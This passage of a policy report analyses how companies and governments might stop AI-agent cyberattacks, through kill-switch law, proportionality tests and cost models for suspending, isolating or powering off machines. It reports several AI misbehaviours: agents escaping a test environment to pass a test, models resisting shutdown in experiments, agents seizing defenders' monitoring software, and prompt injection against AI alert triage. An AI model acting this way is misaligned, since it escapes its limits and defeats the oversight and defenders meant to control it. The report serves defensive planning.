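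The bill covers companies rather than buildings, so it wouldn't let anybody shut a data centre where criminals were running an open-weight model. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test, so the company could argue that the bill wouldn't have applied to the best-known incident of the year. Europe's research exemption creates a similar gap. Legislators could close both gaps by exempting a test only while it stays inside its test environment.

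If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, Lieu will have to introduce it again. The Communications Act of 1934 already allows the president to close "wire communication" facilities during a war or threat of war. Nobody has tested whether that term covers a modern data centre, and using this power to stop one agent would be extraordinary.

### Private companies acting for the government

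Under American law, a company that breaks into an attacker's server normally commits a crime, even if the attacker broke in first. In the summer of 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the creation of a program to let approved companies conduct surveillance and disruptive cyber operations, under federal control, against foreign criminal groups. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* explains that the program covers any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against Americans or American interests, unless it is part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one. If intelligence agencies can't clearly show a connection to a government, officials are to assume there isn't one. The memorandum forbids operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

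Companies in the program might disable a server abroad that a Rule 41 warrant can't reach, but the server may not belong to the attacker. If a contractor had traced the July attack on Hugging Face to the container at Modal and wiped that container, it would have harmed an innocent customer and left OpenAI's agents running.

Presuming that a group has no government behind it also seems risky for AI-driven attacks. Criminals and state-backed groups can run the same free software, and investigators may need days to tell them apart.

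The memorandum does not prevent companies from using AI agents for these operations. Just Security recommends that officials certify such agents only after testing them on simulated networks, and that companies keep tamper-proof logs and be able to shut the agents down. It also recommends restricting targets to those where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, which would considerably narrow the range of targets.

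### When an emergency begins

Even where somebody has the power to act, there is little agreement on when to use it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, examined cases in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. It found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found that AI companies' safety frameworks differed on when to move to stronger measures. Officials have the same problem even when the agent is still under a criminal's control.

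The 2026 proposals only partly specify when officials may act. The AI Kill Switch Act sets numerical thresholds for one kind of incident, at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but officials can confirm those only after the harm has happened. The British amendment would allow earlier action on "reasonable grounds", but would leave the minister to decide what that means during an emergency.

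In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes a new agency that would match its remedy to the danger. It might require a patch and monitoring for a narrow way around a model's safeguards, or more limited access and more logging for a moderate risk of misuse. If users could get past the safeguards on a highly dangerous ability, the agency could restrict access temporarily. For acute threats, it would complete an emergency review within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency published written findings within 30 days.

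This process would have suited the dispute over Fable 5, in which no known attack was under way, but it is too slow for an attack that takes 11 hours. In such an attack, officials would need to act before the review, under an order that expires within a day or two unless a reviewer confirms it. The agency would also need far more people. Its likely core, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has about 30 staff, although it has already completed more than 40 evaluations.

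### What to settle beforehand

Attacks can come at any hour, and OpenAI's main alerts all came at weekends. A data centre therefore needs a named person who can order each step, with a deputy for nights and holidays. The agreement should also specify who has the final say if, for example, the cloud provider wants to isolate one machine and the building operator wants to cut power to the room.

The staff who receive an order need a way to check that it is genuine. Otherwise, an attacker could shut down a data centre by impersonating a minister, which would be much easier than hacking it. The British amendment would require secure communication channels, which would serve this purpose. It would also require regular drills, which would show whether the contact numbers work, whether the breakers cut off the right machines, and how long each step takes. RAND similarly recommends that developers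 agree on protocols and practise them.

Compensation is harder to settle. The British amendment would let the High Court order it for an operator affected by the minister's emergency enforcement powers, while the American bill provides none. An operator that expects to pay for every mistaken shutdown will want overwhelming evidence before it acts. Operators would probably cooperate faster if the government promised to cover losses from mistaken orders, and officials would have to consider the cost to the public budget. A fund could pay tenants as well as the operator, but it would need a limit because the losses of tenants' customers could be enormous. Anyone whose negligence caused the emergency shouldn't be compensated.

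### The risk of abuse

The strongest objection is that a government will use such powers against its critics. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one party early access to the best AI models before an election, or that holds back one model while approving another from a company in which the president's family has invested. The suspicion has some basis. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, after the company insisted on limits to military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. These events don't prove that the order was retaliation, but they show why customers and courts need to see the evidence behind such an order.

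A minister who can close a data centre could abuse that power to take a newspaper offline. Governments already cut off the internet during protests and elections, and Access Now, a digital-rights group, counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024.

Rasser answers that the present system is already open to abuse. In June, Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, took its findings privately to a cabinet secretary. The public saw no independent assessment before the models became unavailable. A law that required published reasons and judicial review would make abuse harder. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also argues for legislation, because it would bind the next administration as well as this one.

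This argument for replacing improvised powers with written ones is persuasive, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A statute makes a power easier to use, and a court ruling two months later can't restore voters' access to a news site that was offline on election day. The most important safeguards are therefore those that work without a court. If an emergency order expires after 48 hours unless an independent reviewer renews it, the government has to keep justifying the shutdown, and the people it cut off don't have to prove their innocence to reconnect.

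## When is a step proportionate?

A step is proportionate only if the harm it is likely to prevent justifies the harm it does. A provider may therefore be wrong to suspend a customer even when it has the right to. Defenders usually have to judge proportionality before they know whether the attack is real.

### The parts of the test

Courts that review limits on constitutional rights usually break proportionality into parts. Barak (2012), in *Proportionality stricto sensu (balancing)*, lists a proper purpose, a rational connection between the measure and that purpose, the least restrictive means, and a reasonable balance between benefit and harm. This test is a good guide for a private cloud company, though it isn't legally binding on one. Stopping an attack is clearly a proper purpose, so a defender must then ask whether the step can work, whether a milder one would do, and whether its harm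 outweighs the harm it prevents.

Suspending a developer's key can't stop an agent that runs an open-weight model on the attacker's own machine, so it isn't a proportionate response to one, however little disruption it causes. Cutting power to a building is disproportionate if isolating one machine would stop the attack just as well. Even if a power cut were the only way to save a shop's customer list, it would be disproportionate if it took down a hospital's records system.

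Many hard cases depend on weighing a step's benefits against its harms, because a milder step rarely works quite as well as a stronger one. Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, describes a ruling on part of the security fence in the West Bank. The court accepted that the fence served security and that no milder measure would work as well. It still ruled against the chosen route, which would have cut residents off from their farmland.

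In another Israeli case, eleven judges considered a blanket restriction on the entry of citizens' spouses from the occupied territories. Five compared the extra security it provided, over the earlier system of individual checks, with the extra harm it did, and found it disproportionate. Five others weighed the two and found it proportionate. A defender considering a stronger step needs to compare its extra protection and extra harm in the same way.

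### Rules between states

International law has its own proportionality test for a state that disables an attacker's server in another country. The test applies to countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break a state's obligations to another state but are lawful because the other state broke its obligations first. Article 51 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility requires countermeasures to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account how serious the wrong was and which rights are at stake.

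Whether a step is proportionate depends on the principles and rights at stake as well as the losses on each side. The United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, which contains the rule and its official commentary, describes a dispute in which France refused to let an American airline change to a different size of aircraft in London. The United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal accepted the suspension, even though it cost the French side more, because an important principle of air transport policy was at stake. But when Hungary abandoned a joint dam project and Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube in response, the International Court of Justice found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

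Under Article 51, proportionality depends on the injury a state has already suffered, but a defender choosing a step also has to consider the harm that step could prevent. In 2022, ransomware paralysed Costa Rica's customs and tax systems and kept doctors from seeing patients' records, so the injury was plain. A state that catches an attack in its first few minutes may have suffered little injury, even if the attack would otherwise have done as much damage.

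According to Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, a state may take countermeasures only if the other state's breach actually happened. A reasonable belief that it did isn't enough. A state that acts on good evidence but turns out to be wrong can be responsible for a breach of its own, although its good faith may count in its favour. A state must also attribute the attack to another state before responding, and it can't respond to an attack that hasn't happened yet, though a series of closely connected attacks may count as one continuing breach.

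The law is more permissive about effects on bystanders. Dias explains that a state may not violate the rights of third parties, but is generally not responsible for incidental effects on their interests. If several measures would be effective and one has reversible effects, the state must choose that one. These rules don't apply to most steps a defender might take, because a provider that suspends its own customer, or a government that cuts power to a building on its own soil, usually breaks no obligation to another state.

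A state may use force in self-defence against an armed attack, but few cyberattacks qualify as one. *The inherent right to self-defence and proportionality in jus ad bellum* (2013) distinguishes two common tests of whether such force is proportionate. The "tit for tat" test compares the force with the attack, and the "means-end" test is whether the force was necessary for a legitimate aim. The article argues that disputes about proportionality are often disputes about the aim, such as whether a state may only repel the present attack or may also deter later ones. Cyber defenders must also choose an aim, and if they aim to prevent every attack a criminal group might ever carry out, they can justify almost any step against it.

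### A simple model

Suppose a defender suspects an attack that would do harm H if nobody stopped it, and the probability that it is real is p. A step costs C whether or not the attack is real, and C includes the collateral cost to other people. If the attack is real, the step prevents a share e of the harm. The expected total loss is

C + p(1 − e)H

and the defender should choose the step for which this is lowest. A stronger step b beats a weaker step a when

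p > (C_b − C_a) / (H(e_b − e_a))

The numerator is the extra cost of the stronger step, and the denominator is the extra harm that step prevents if the attack is real. The figures in the next table are made up but plausible. Each threshold is for choosing a step over the one above it or, in the case of suspension, over doing nothing.

| Step | C | e | Worth taking above, if H is $500 million | Worth taking above, if H is $5 billion |
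|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a credential | $10,000 | 0.4 | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| Isolate the machines | $2 million | 0.8 | About 1% | About 0.1% |
| Emergency power-off | $60 million | 0.95 | About 77% | About 8% |

For example, when H is $500 million, isolation costs $1.99 million more than suspension and prevents another 40% of H, or $200 million, so its threshold is 1.99 / 200, or about 1%. The expected losses show how much a wrong choice can cost at that value of H.

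| Step | p = 0.1% | p = 10% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0.5 million | $50 million | $450 million |
| Suspend | $0.3 million | $30 million | $270 million |
| Isolate | $2.1 million | $12 million | $92 million |
| Power off | $60 million | $62.5 million | $82.5 million |

The threshold for cutting power is high because isolation already prevents most of the harm. It would be 22% instead of 77% if the defender compared a power cut only with suspension, and 13% if they compared it only with doing nothing. A power cut may therefore be better than letting the attack continue but still worse than isolation.

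The thresholds also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. If it is ransomware already inside the network it is attacking, isolation from the outside might prevent only half the harm, and the threshold for cutting power would fall to 26%. If the agent has copies in other buildings and a power cut would prevent only 80% of the harm, the power cut would prevent no more harm than isolation and would never be worth the extra cost.

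Most attacks do much less than $500 million of harm. If H is $100,000, suspending a credential that a customer's business depends on, at a cost of $10,000, is worthwhile only if the attack is at least 25% likely to be real. Isolation, at a cost of $2 million, would never be worthwhile.

### What an alarm is worth

A very accurate detector can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a provider checks a million sessions, 100 of which are attacks. Its detector flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless sessions. It catches 99 attacks but also flags 9,999 harmless sessions, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are real, and p after an alarm is just under 1%.

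In 2000, Stefan Axelsson described how this problem, known as the base-rate fallacy, affects intrusion detection. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that a 1% false-alarm rate means thousands of false alarms a day with realistic amounts of traffic. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite research in which as many as 99% of alarms in some workplaces were false, about the same as in this example. They also cite a finding that security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and never review 67% of them. Defenders can write exceptions to a rule that raises too many false alarms, but *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that these exceptions accumulate and persist, and each one could hide a real attack.

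Stronger steps become proportionate as evidence accumulates. With H at $500 million, one alarm justifies suspending a credential but not quite isolation. If another detector of the same accuracy also raises an alarm, and the two detectors' errors are independent, p rises to about 50%, well above the threshold for isolation. A third such alarm raises p to about 99%, enough to justify cutting the power.

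Real detectors tend to make the same mistakes. An authorised penetration test might set off all three. Phoning the customer could then be much more informative than adding another detector, provided the call reaches the customer rather than the attacker.

AI can sort alarms faster than people, but so far it has not solved the problem of false alarms. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent that investigates alerts. The agent recognised 97.1% of real incidents and rejected 73% of 319 false alarms. Human analysts typically recognise 85 to 90% of real incidents and reject 70 to 80% of false alarms. The agent did worst on password-guessing alerts, where it rejected only 61% of the false ones. If its overall rates held for the provider's 10,098 alarms, about 3.5% of the alarms it accepted would be real. That is high enough to justify isolation but far too low to justify a power cut.

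*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a whole chain of detection tools, with Google's Gemini model at the end, in simulated organisations. The chain caught 61% of attacks and raised 5.8 false alarms a day. In an organisation that suffers one attack a week, only about 1.5% of its alerts would be real. The study also concludes that the earlier tools largely determine the chain's quality, so a better model at the end may not help much.

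Sorting alerts faster is useful even if the sorting is no more accurate. In an exercise that Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe, a partly autonomous system cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes and halved the number of alerts that people had to review. During an 11-hour attack, the faster response could let defenders act near the beginning instead of near the end. However, attackers can hide instructions in the material the AI examines, which may cause it to dismiss a real alarm.

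### Detecting and identifying AI agents

Detection tools will probably miss AI agents more often than ordinary malware. Many tools look for code or behaviour seen in earlier attacks, and agents can change both. PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google documented in 2025, contains a prompt asking a Gemini model to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour. Malicious agents can also use the same administrative tools as the legitimate agents companies now run on their networks. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore expect signs of agent activity to be harder to establish and to go out of date sooner.

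Under one proposal, hospitals, banks and other critical services would require AI agents to carry an identifier that others can verify cryptographically. In the proposal's hypothetical example, a hospital's agent submits an insurance claim and then starts requesting a patient's old records, which its permissions don't cover. The insurer blocks that one agent and contacts the hospital, which finds that somebody has hijacked the agent. The identifier lets the insurer take this milder step instead of blocking all the hospital's traffic.

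A missing identifier is much weaker evidence. Many harmless agents won't have one, and an agent working through an ordinary web browser may look just like a person. The lack of an identifier could justify closer logging or a lower request limit, but hardly a suspension. Attackers can also steal identifiers or keep changing them.

Decoys may provide better evidence, since few people have a legitimate reason to use them. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that also identify the software behind an attack. One is a server that appears to offer login keys for electrical substations, but an AI agent must first name its model, write some text and wait for a delayed reply. Models differ in how they write, and harnesses, the programs that connect models to their tools, differ in how long they wait before giving up. The decoys identified the right model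 out of 15 about 90% of the time and, in a separate test, the right harness out of four 92% of the time. When the researchers told agents to give a false model name, the names became unreliable, but the writing still helped to identify the model.

This information can help a defender decide whether to contact a model developer or go straight to the cloud provider. A wrong guess about the model does little harm, because the developer will probably find no matching activity. But the defender gets this information only if the decoy fools the agent. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attack agent identified 97% of a set of open-source decoys when given a list of clues, compared with 19% without it.

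Investigators can learn almost nothing about who is behind an attack from the model used, because anyone can rent or download the same one. They often attribute attacks by comparing an intruder's techniques with those of known groups. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. In ten successful attacks on a simulated company network, 55 to 80% of the techniques each agent used matched the official profile of the group it was imitating.

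This doesn't prove that an agent could fool experienced investigators, who also look at servers, malware and stolen money. In eight of the ten attacks, the agents also took over the defenders' own monitoring software and used it to send commands, which none of the profiles included. But a small criminal group can now cheaply imitate a foreign intelligence service, so techniques alone are poor grounds for blaming a government.

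A defender often doesn't need to know who the attacker is. A cloud provider can suspend a credential or isolate a machine based on evidence of what it is doing, whether the cause is a criminal, a spy or a faulty test. A state needs more evidence before it takes countermeasures against another state, and collecting it may take weeks. It therefore makes sense to respond to a fast attack first with steps on the defender's own systems that don't depend on attribution.

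### A severity framework for loss of control

In May 2026, Gruetzemacher published a proposed severity framework for incidents in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly. It separates adversarial incidents, in which the system deliberately resists control, from accidental ones, such as many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can intervene. It assigns measures to three classes of severity.

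| Class | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, approval by a person |
| 1 | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency controls on computing |
| 2 | Shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure | Shutdowns across several countries, separation of infrastructure across borders |

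Accidental incidents call for automatic circuit breakers that people can quickly reset, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. Against an adversarial system, officials would authorise each stronger measure deliberately and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

This distinction may be hard to apply while an incident is under way. OpenAI's agents deliberately broke out of their test environment in July, but only to pass the test. An agent that carries out a criminal's orders is still under its operator's control. The framework also leaves out detection and verification, so it doesn't specify how sure officials need to be about which kind of incident they face.

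Gruetzemacher suggests that the damage needed to justify a class of measures should be roughly as large as the damage those measures would do. This is a simple version of the balancing test, but it works only if officials are certain about the threat and the measures stop all the harm. Suppose a power cut costs $60 million and prevents 95% of the harm, and there is a 50% chance that the alarm is false. The threatened harm must then exceed $126 million to justify the cut. If isolation is also available at the earlier figures, the threatened harm must exceed $773 million before a power cut is the better choice. Officials should also compare the cost of a measure with the damage they expect rather than the damage already done, which may be small while there is still time to stop an attack.

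### Objections to the model

The obvious objection is that nobody knows p. A provider can count how often its past alarms turned out to be real, but it has no such record for a new kind of attack. Anyone who wants a particular step can also choose a value of p that justifies it.

However, the defender only needs to know p well enough to choose between the steps. With H at $500 million, isolation is the best choice whether p is 5% or 50%. Large errors in H may not matter either. If p is 10%, isolation is best for any H between about $50 million and $3.9 billion. Looking for more evidence is worthwhile when a reasonable change in the estimate would lead to a different step. Companies can also write down the thresholds before an incident, when they have less reason to skew them.

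**Catastrophic harm.** When H is very large, the formula favours drastic steps even if the attack is unlikely to be real. If an attack could do $10 trillion of harm, the formula would favour cutting power over isolation at a probability of about one in 26,000, so a single alarm that is 1% likely to be real would be more than enough. A provider that followed this rule for all 10,098 alarms in the earlier example would do about $600 billion of damage.

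Part of the mistake is to multiply the probability of any attack by the harm of the worst one. If only one real attack in 100,000 could cause a catastrophe, an alarm with a 1% chance of being real has about a one in ten million chance of signalling one, far below the threshold. Drastic steps can also have terrible but very unlikely consequences, which the defender must count too. An agent able to do trillions of dollars of damage would probably have copies elsewhere, so cutting the power to one building might achieve very little.

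An important exception is the short period Gruetzemacher describes, in which a highly capable system has begun to operate independently but still depends on computers that people can identify. One power cut could then prevent nearly all the harm, and waiting for strong evidence could be disastrous. As with hardwired switches, the best place to allow power cuts on weaker evidence is an AI developer's own cluster. For shared buildings, requiring a minimum probability of, say, 10% before any power cut seems a reasonable safeguard against frightening but poorly supported estimates. This minimum would not affect the $500 million case, where the threshold is already 77%.

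**Costs that fall on others.** The person who decides may not bear the cost. Suppose a power cut would cost everybody $60 million in total but the building operator only $5 million, and the alternative is isolation at $2 million. If the operator counts only its own losses, its threshold is 4% instead of 77%. An operator could also make the opposite mistake and fail to act if all the attack's victims are elsewhere, because its own losses give it no reason to. C and H therefore have to include everybody's losses.

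Even a complete total of the losses in dollars doesn't settle whether a step is fair, because it could justify interrupting a hospital's computers to protect a bank's money. The Israeli court rejected a similar trade in the fence case, even though the state compensated the owners of the seized land. A defender could reasonably rule out any step likely to endanger patients unless the attack itself threatens lives. If there is time, moving the hospital's work elsewhere before cutting power would be better still.

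**Steps that can't be undone.** The model treats the decision as a single choice, but a defender can take a mild step, learn more and then take a stronger one. Suppose p is 50%, H is $500 million, and the attack would do its damage evenly over ten hours. The expected loss is $72.5 million if the defender cuts the power immediately and $52 million if the defender only isolates the machines.

Now suppose an hour's investigation would establish for certain whether the attack is real. The defender isolates the machines first, which leaves $100 million of harm if the attack is real, including $10 million during that hour. If it is real, the defender then cuts power, which costs another $60 million and reduces the remaining $90 million of harm to $22.5 million. With a 50% chance that the attack is real, the expected loss is 2 + 0.5 × (10 + 60 + 22.5), or about $48 million. Waiting is better than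 either immediate choice because the defender cuts power only if the attack is real.

Waiting is much less attractive if most of the harm would occur in the first hour. The attack may also cause irreversible harm, such as by publishing patients' records or copying a dangerous model to another country. The defender may then have to take a drastic step, such as cutting a building's power, before the investigation is finished, because the owner can turn the power back on if the step was a mistake.

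## How a response can make the conflict worse

Starting with a mild step makes sense if most alarms are false, if the step helps to show whether the attack is real, and if the attacker gains little in the meantime. Defenders have good evidence that most alarms are false. The other two conditions depend on how the attacker reacts.

### What a mild step reveals

When a provider suspends a key, an honest customer will probably call to complain, while an attacker with a supply of stolen keys may switch to another within seconds. Suppose an alarm has a 1% chance of being real, half of all attackers switch keys within a minute, and one honest customer in a thousand does the same. A switch within a minute then raises the probability of a real attack to about 83%. But many companies have backup keys. If 2% of honest customers have software that switches keys automatically, the probability rises only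 to about 20%.

When an attacker reacts by switching keys, the provider learns that the alarm was correct, but the attacker still has access and now knows that somebody is watching.

### What a warned attacker can do

A response can alert the attacker, who may then stop hiding and run many copies of the agent at once, start encrypting files early, or delete the logs. The attacker can also move the agent to other computers. An open-weight model can be downloaded almost anywhere, so the attacker needs to transfer only the program that runs the agent, its credentials and its history, which might total less than a megabyte. Some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down in laboratory experiments, so an agent might also react without being told to.

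Attackers prepare for mild responses. The thief in Google's report who used "burn and rotate" watched the victim's billing page, and McColo's customers used a few hours of restored connection to save a botnet. OpenAI's agents reached the internet again on July 8, days after losing their credentials, although they were trying to pass a test rather than responding to the defenders.

Many attackers, however, will not notice the response. Keys expire and connections fail all the time, and a criminal whose agents are attacking hundreds of companies may not investigate one failure. The operators of GTG-1002, who spent minutes reviewing hours of Claude's work, might have taken a while to notice that a single account had stopped working.

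A small extension of the earlier cost model shows when a warning matters. It keeps the $500 million attack, spread evenly over ten hours, and the $60 million power cut that prevents 95% of the remaining harm. The defender can cut the power now. Alternatively, the defender can suspend the agent's key, spend an hour establishing whether the attack is real, and cut the power only if it is. The agent has a session token, so the suspension doesn't slow it. With probability q, the agent moves elsewhere during the hour and does all its damage anyway. If p is the probability that the attack is real, the expected losses in millions of dollars are

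Cut the power now: 60 + 25p

Suspend the key first: p(132.5 + 427.5q)

The table adds a third choice, isolating the machines during the hour instead of suspending the key. It uses the earlier figures for isolation and assumes that the isolated agent can't move.

| Probability that the attack is real | Cut the power now | Suspend first, if the agent never moves | Chance of moving above which cutting now is better than suspending | Isolate first |
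|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $62.5 million | $13 million | None | $11 million |
| 20% | $65 million | $27 million | 45% | $21 million |
| 30% | $67.5 million | $40 million | 22% | $30 million |
| 50% | $72.5 million | $66 million | 3% | $48 million |

When the evidence is weak, the defender should suspend the key first, even if the agent is certain to move. When the attack is 50% likely to be real, even a 3% chance that the agent moves makes cutting power immediately better than suspending the key. Isolating first has the lowest expected loss in every row because it keeps the agent in place while the defender investigates. It loses this advantage if the agent already has copies elsewhere.

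### Acting before the agent spreads

The case for acting at once is that an agent becomes much harder to remove as it spreads. A single surviving copy could restart the others. If a defender has a 90% chance of finding and stopping each copy, and the chances are independent, the defender has a 35% chance of stopping all ten copies if there are ten, and about a 0.5% chance of stopping them all if there are fifty.

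Decisive action also has to be possible in time to work. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) argue that officials would most want to cut the power when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware they can identify. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this quickly. If the companies involved didn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. For now, then, usually only the owners of the machines can act decisively in the first hour.

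Decisive action makes every false alarm expensive. If a provider permanently closed the account after each alarm, and a wrongful closure cost the customer $20,000 on average, the 9,999 false alarms in the earlier example would cost customers about $200 million. Suspending each account for an hour instead, at a cost of $500 per customer, would bring the total down to about $5 million. A provider that kept closing honest customers' accounts would also soon raise its alarm threshold or switch the system off, and would then respond more slowly to a real attack.

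### Silent isolation and simultaneous steps

A defender can often avoid this choice by making the first step hard to notice or by taking several mild steps at once.

A defender can isolate a machine quietly by setting its firewall to drop connections instead of rejecting them. A program is notified immediately when its connection is rejected, but when the connection is dropped it keeps waiting, for about two minutes by default on Linux, and can't easily distinguish the block from a slow server. Sending the agent to a sandbox that imitates the real network could hide the isolation for longer, but a capable agent may recognise the imitation.

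To take several steps at once, the defender first lists the attacker's known keys, tokens and machines and writes the rules to block them, without switching anything off. The defender then suspends the keys, denies the tokens, isolates the machines and stops the account from creating new ones, all within a few seconds. Every step is reversible, so if the alarm is false, the customer loses little more than they would from isolation alone. If the contract requires notice, the provider can send it at the same time.

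The attack continues while the defender prepares a response, so providers should write most of the rules in advance. The response also works only against the keys and machines the defender knows about. If the attacker uses several companies' services, those companies should act together, but contacting them takes time and someone might alert the attacker.

This seems the best default when an agent could move quickly. A single mild step is still better when the alarm is weak and the customer would lose a lot from isolation.

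### Agents outside data centres

If cloud providers become good at removing agents, attackers have more reason to run them on hijacked office servers and home computers. These machines have thousands of separate owners, few of whom have security staff. Cleaning them could take even longer than removing the PlugX malware, which deleted itself on command.

The agent would probably lose some ability in the move. A good gaming computer might have a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with 32 billion parameters, which takes up 16 gigabytes if each parameter is compressed to four bits. A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 gigabytes, or at least 21 such cards. An attacker could divide the model between 21 homes, but home internet connections would make it very slow.

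Pressure on data centres may push AI agents onto hijacked computers, where they would be weaker but harder to remove. That could still be a good result, because police already contain large botnets for years without eliminating them, though it would be worse for the owners of those computers.

### Attackers who want the outage

An attacker may be trying to provoke a shutdown. Suppose a criminal wants to take a stock exchange offline and finds out which data centre it uses. Breaking into the exchange could take months, so the criminal instead rents a machine in the same building for a few hundred dollars and runs an AI agent that conspicuously attacks hospitals. If the building's operator responds by cutting the power, the exchange goes offline, as the criminal intended.

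Defenders' precautions have caused serious outages. In May 2021, ransomware infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and petrol stations across the south-east ran out of fuel. The criminals apparently wanted a ransom rather than a shortage, but other attackers could provoke a shutdown deliberately. Attackers haven't yet had much reason to try this with data centres, but an announced policy of cutting the power in response to attacks would give them one.

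The same trick works on a smaller scale. Somebody who steals a competitor's AI key could use it for obvious crimes until the developer closes the competitor's account.

To make provocation less attractive, operators should respond to one tenant's behaviour with steps that affect only that tenant, if those can work. They should also look for evidence that the attacker doesn't control. An attacker can easily fake threatening messages from a machine, but would find it much harder to fake a hospital's confirmation that its systems are failing. Restoring service quickly also helps, because the attacker gains less from a ten-minute outage than from a ten-hour one.

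### Automatic defences that set each other off

Defenders increasingly respond to attacks automatically, and one company's response can look like an attack to another. Suppose a cloud provider's software wrongly isolates a retailer's machines. The retailer's software moves the work to a second provider, where it logs in from new addresses, creates new credentials and orders hundreds of machines within a minute. Someone who had stolen the retailer's account would do much the same, so the second provider's software suspends the account.

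If each automatic response sets off r others on average, and r is less than 1, a single false alarm leads to 1/(1 − r) responses in total. That is two responses if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the responses may keep multiplying until somebody intervenes or there is nothing left to disconnect. A company can't measure r by testing its own system alone, because r depends on how other companies' systems react.

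Limiting how many customers the software can cut off per hour would reduce this risk. Companies could also warn each other when they move a large workload in an emergency. They could require a person's approval before their software acts on a warning sign that another company's defences might have caused.

Hasty defence can itself do damage. In November 2026, computer failures disrupted Microsoft 365, United and Delta Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* reports that government officials said neither hostile governments nor criminals were responsible. Companies appear to have caused the failures while trying to repair flaws that AI programs had found. It would be easy to mistake such a wave of failures for an attack by another country.

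### Machines in another country

When a government disables a server abroad, the country hosting it sees a foreign intrusion followed by an outage, but can't see the motive. The access needed to stop an agent could also let the intruder spy on the network or sabotage it later, so the host country has reason to suspect either. The server may also support a hospital or an army unit that the intruding government didn't know about. Under the rules behind Article 51, a good-faith mistake about who was responsible might not make the act lawful.

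The safer course is to ask the host country to act. This takes time, and if that country's government is behind the attack, the request warns the attacker. Governments also need working channels for such requests, and these can become unavailable when they are most needed. In 2013, the United States and Russia extended their crisis communications link to cover serious cyber incidents, but in November 2024, the Kremlin said their hotline was not in use.

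A government can also easily blame the wrong country. Attackers relay their traffic through other people's machines, and AI agents can imitate the techniques of foreign intelligence services. An attack may also come from a company's test rather than a government. According to *US v China* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, news broke during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September that an OpenAI model had hacked Australian government servers. Australia, as an American ally, could expect an explanation, but a rival of the United States might have suspected a state operation and retaliated before anyone at OpenAI knew what the model had done.

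RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials advising the president on a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, that the cause was uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive. In the scenario, the agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and undermining economies and armed forces. Correct attribution emerged as key to shaping other countries' responses. A week is long enough for fifteen consecutive 11-hour attacks, so officials would have to choose their first steps without knowing the cause.

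States have hacked each other for decades, and this has rarely led to serious escalation. In 2017, the Russian malware NotPetya spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets and cost companies worldwide billions of dollars, but no government treated it as grounds for war. War is extremely destructive, and governments usually have time to talk first. A cross-border response is therefore most dangerous when the other side believes it has to decide within minutes.

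### The proposal for mutual sabotage

Some strategists want states to deliberately threaten each other's AI data centres. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It concerns superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that no great power would wait while a rival built superintelligence, because the rival might then dominate everyone else.

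Under MAIM, states would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with a model so that it performs worse than its developers expected. They could then move to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it, and finally to physical strikes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar series of threats and points out that the threats alone might persuade countries to restrain their own projects. The arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it.

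The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could retaliate, but the mechanism is different. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that under MAIM, a state would sabotage a project when it saw an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. The threat of sabotage could work even if nobody could prove who had carried it out.

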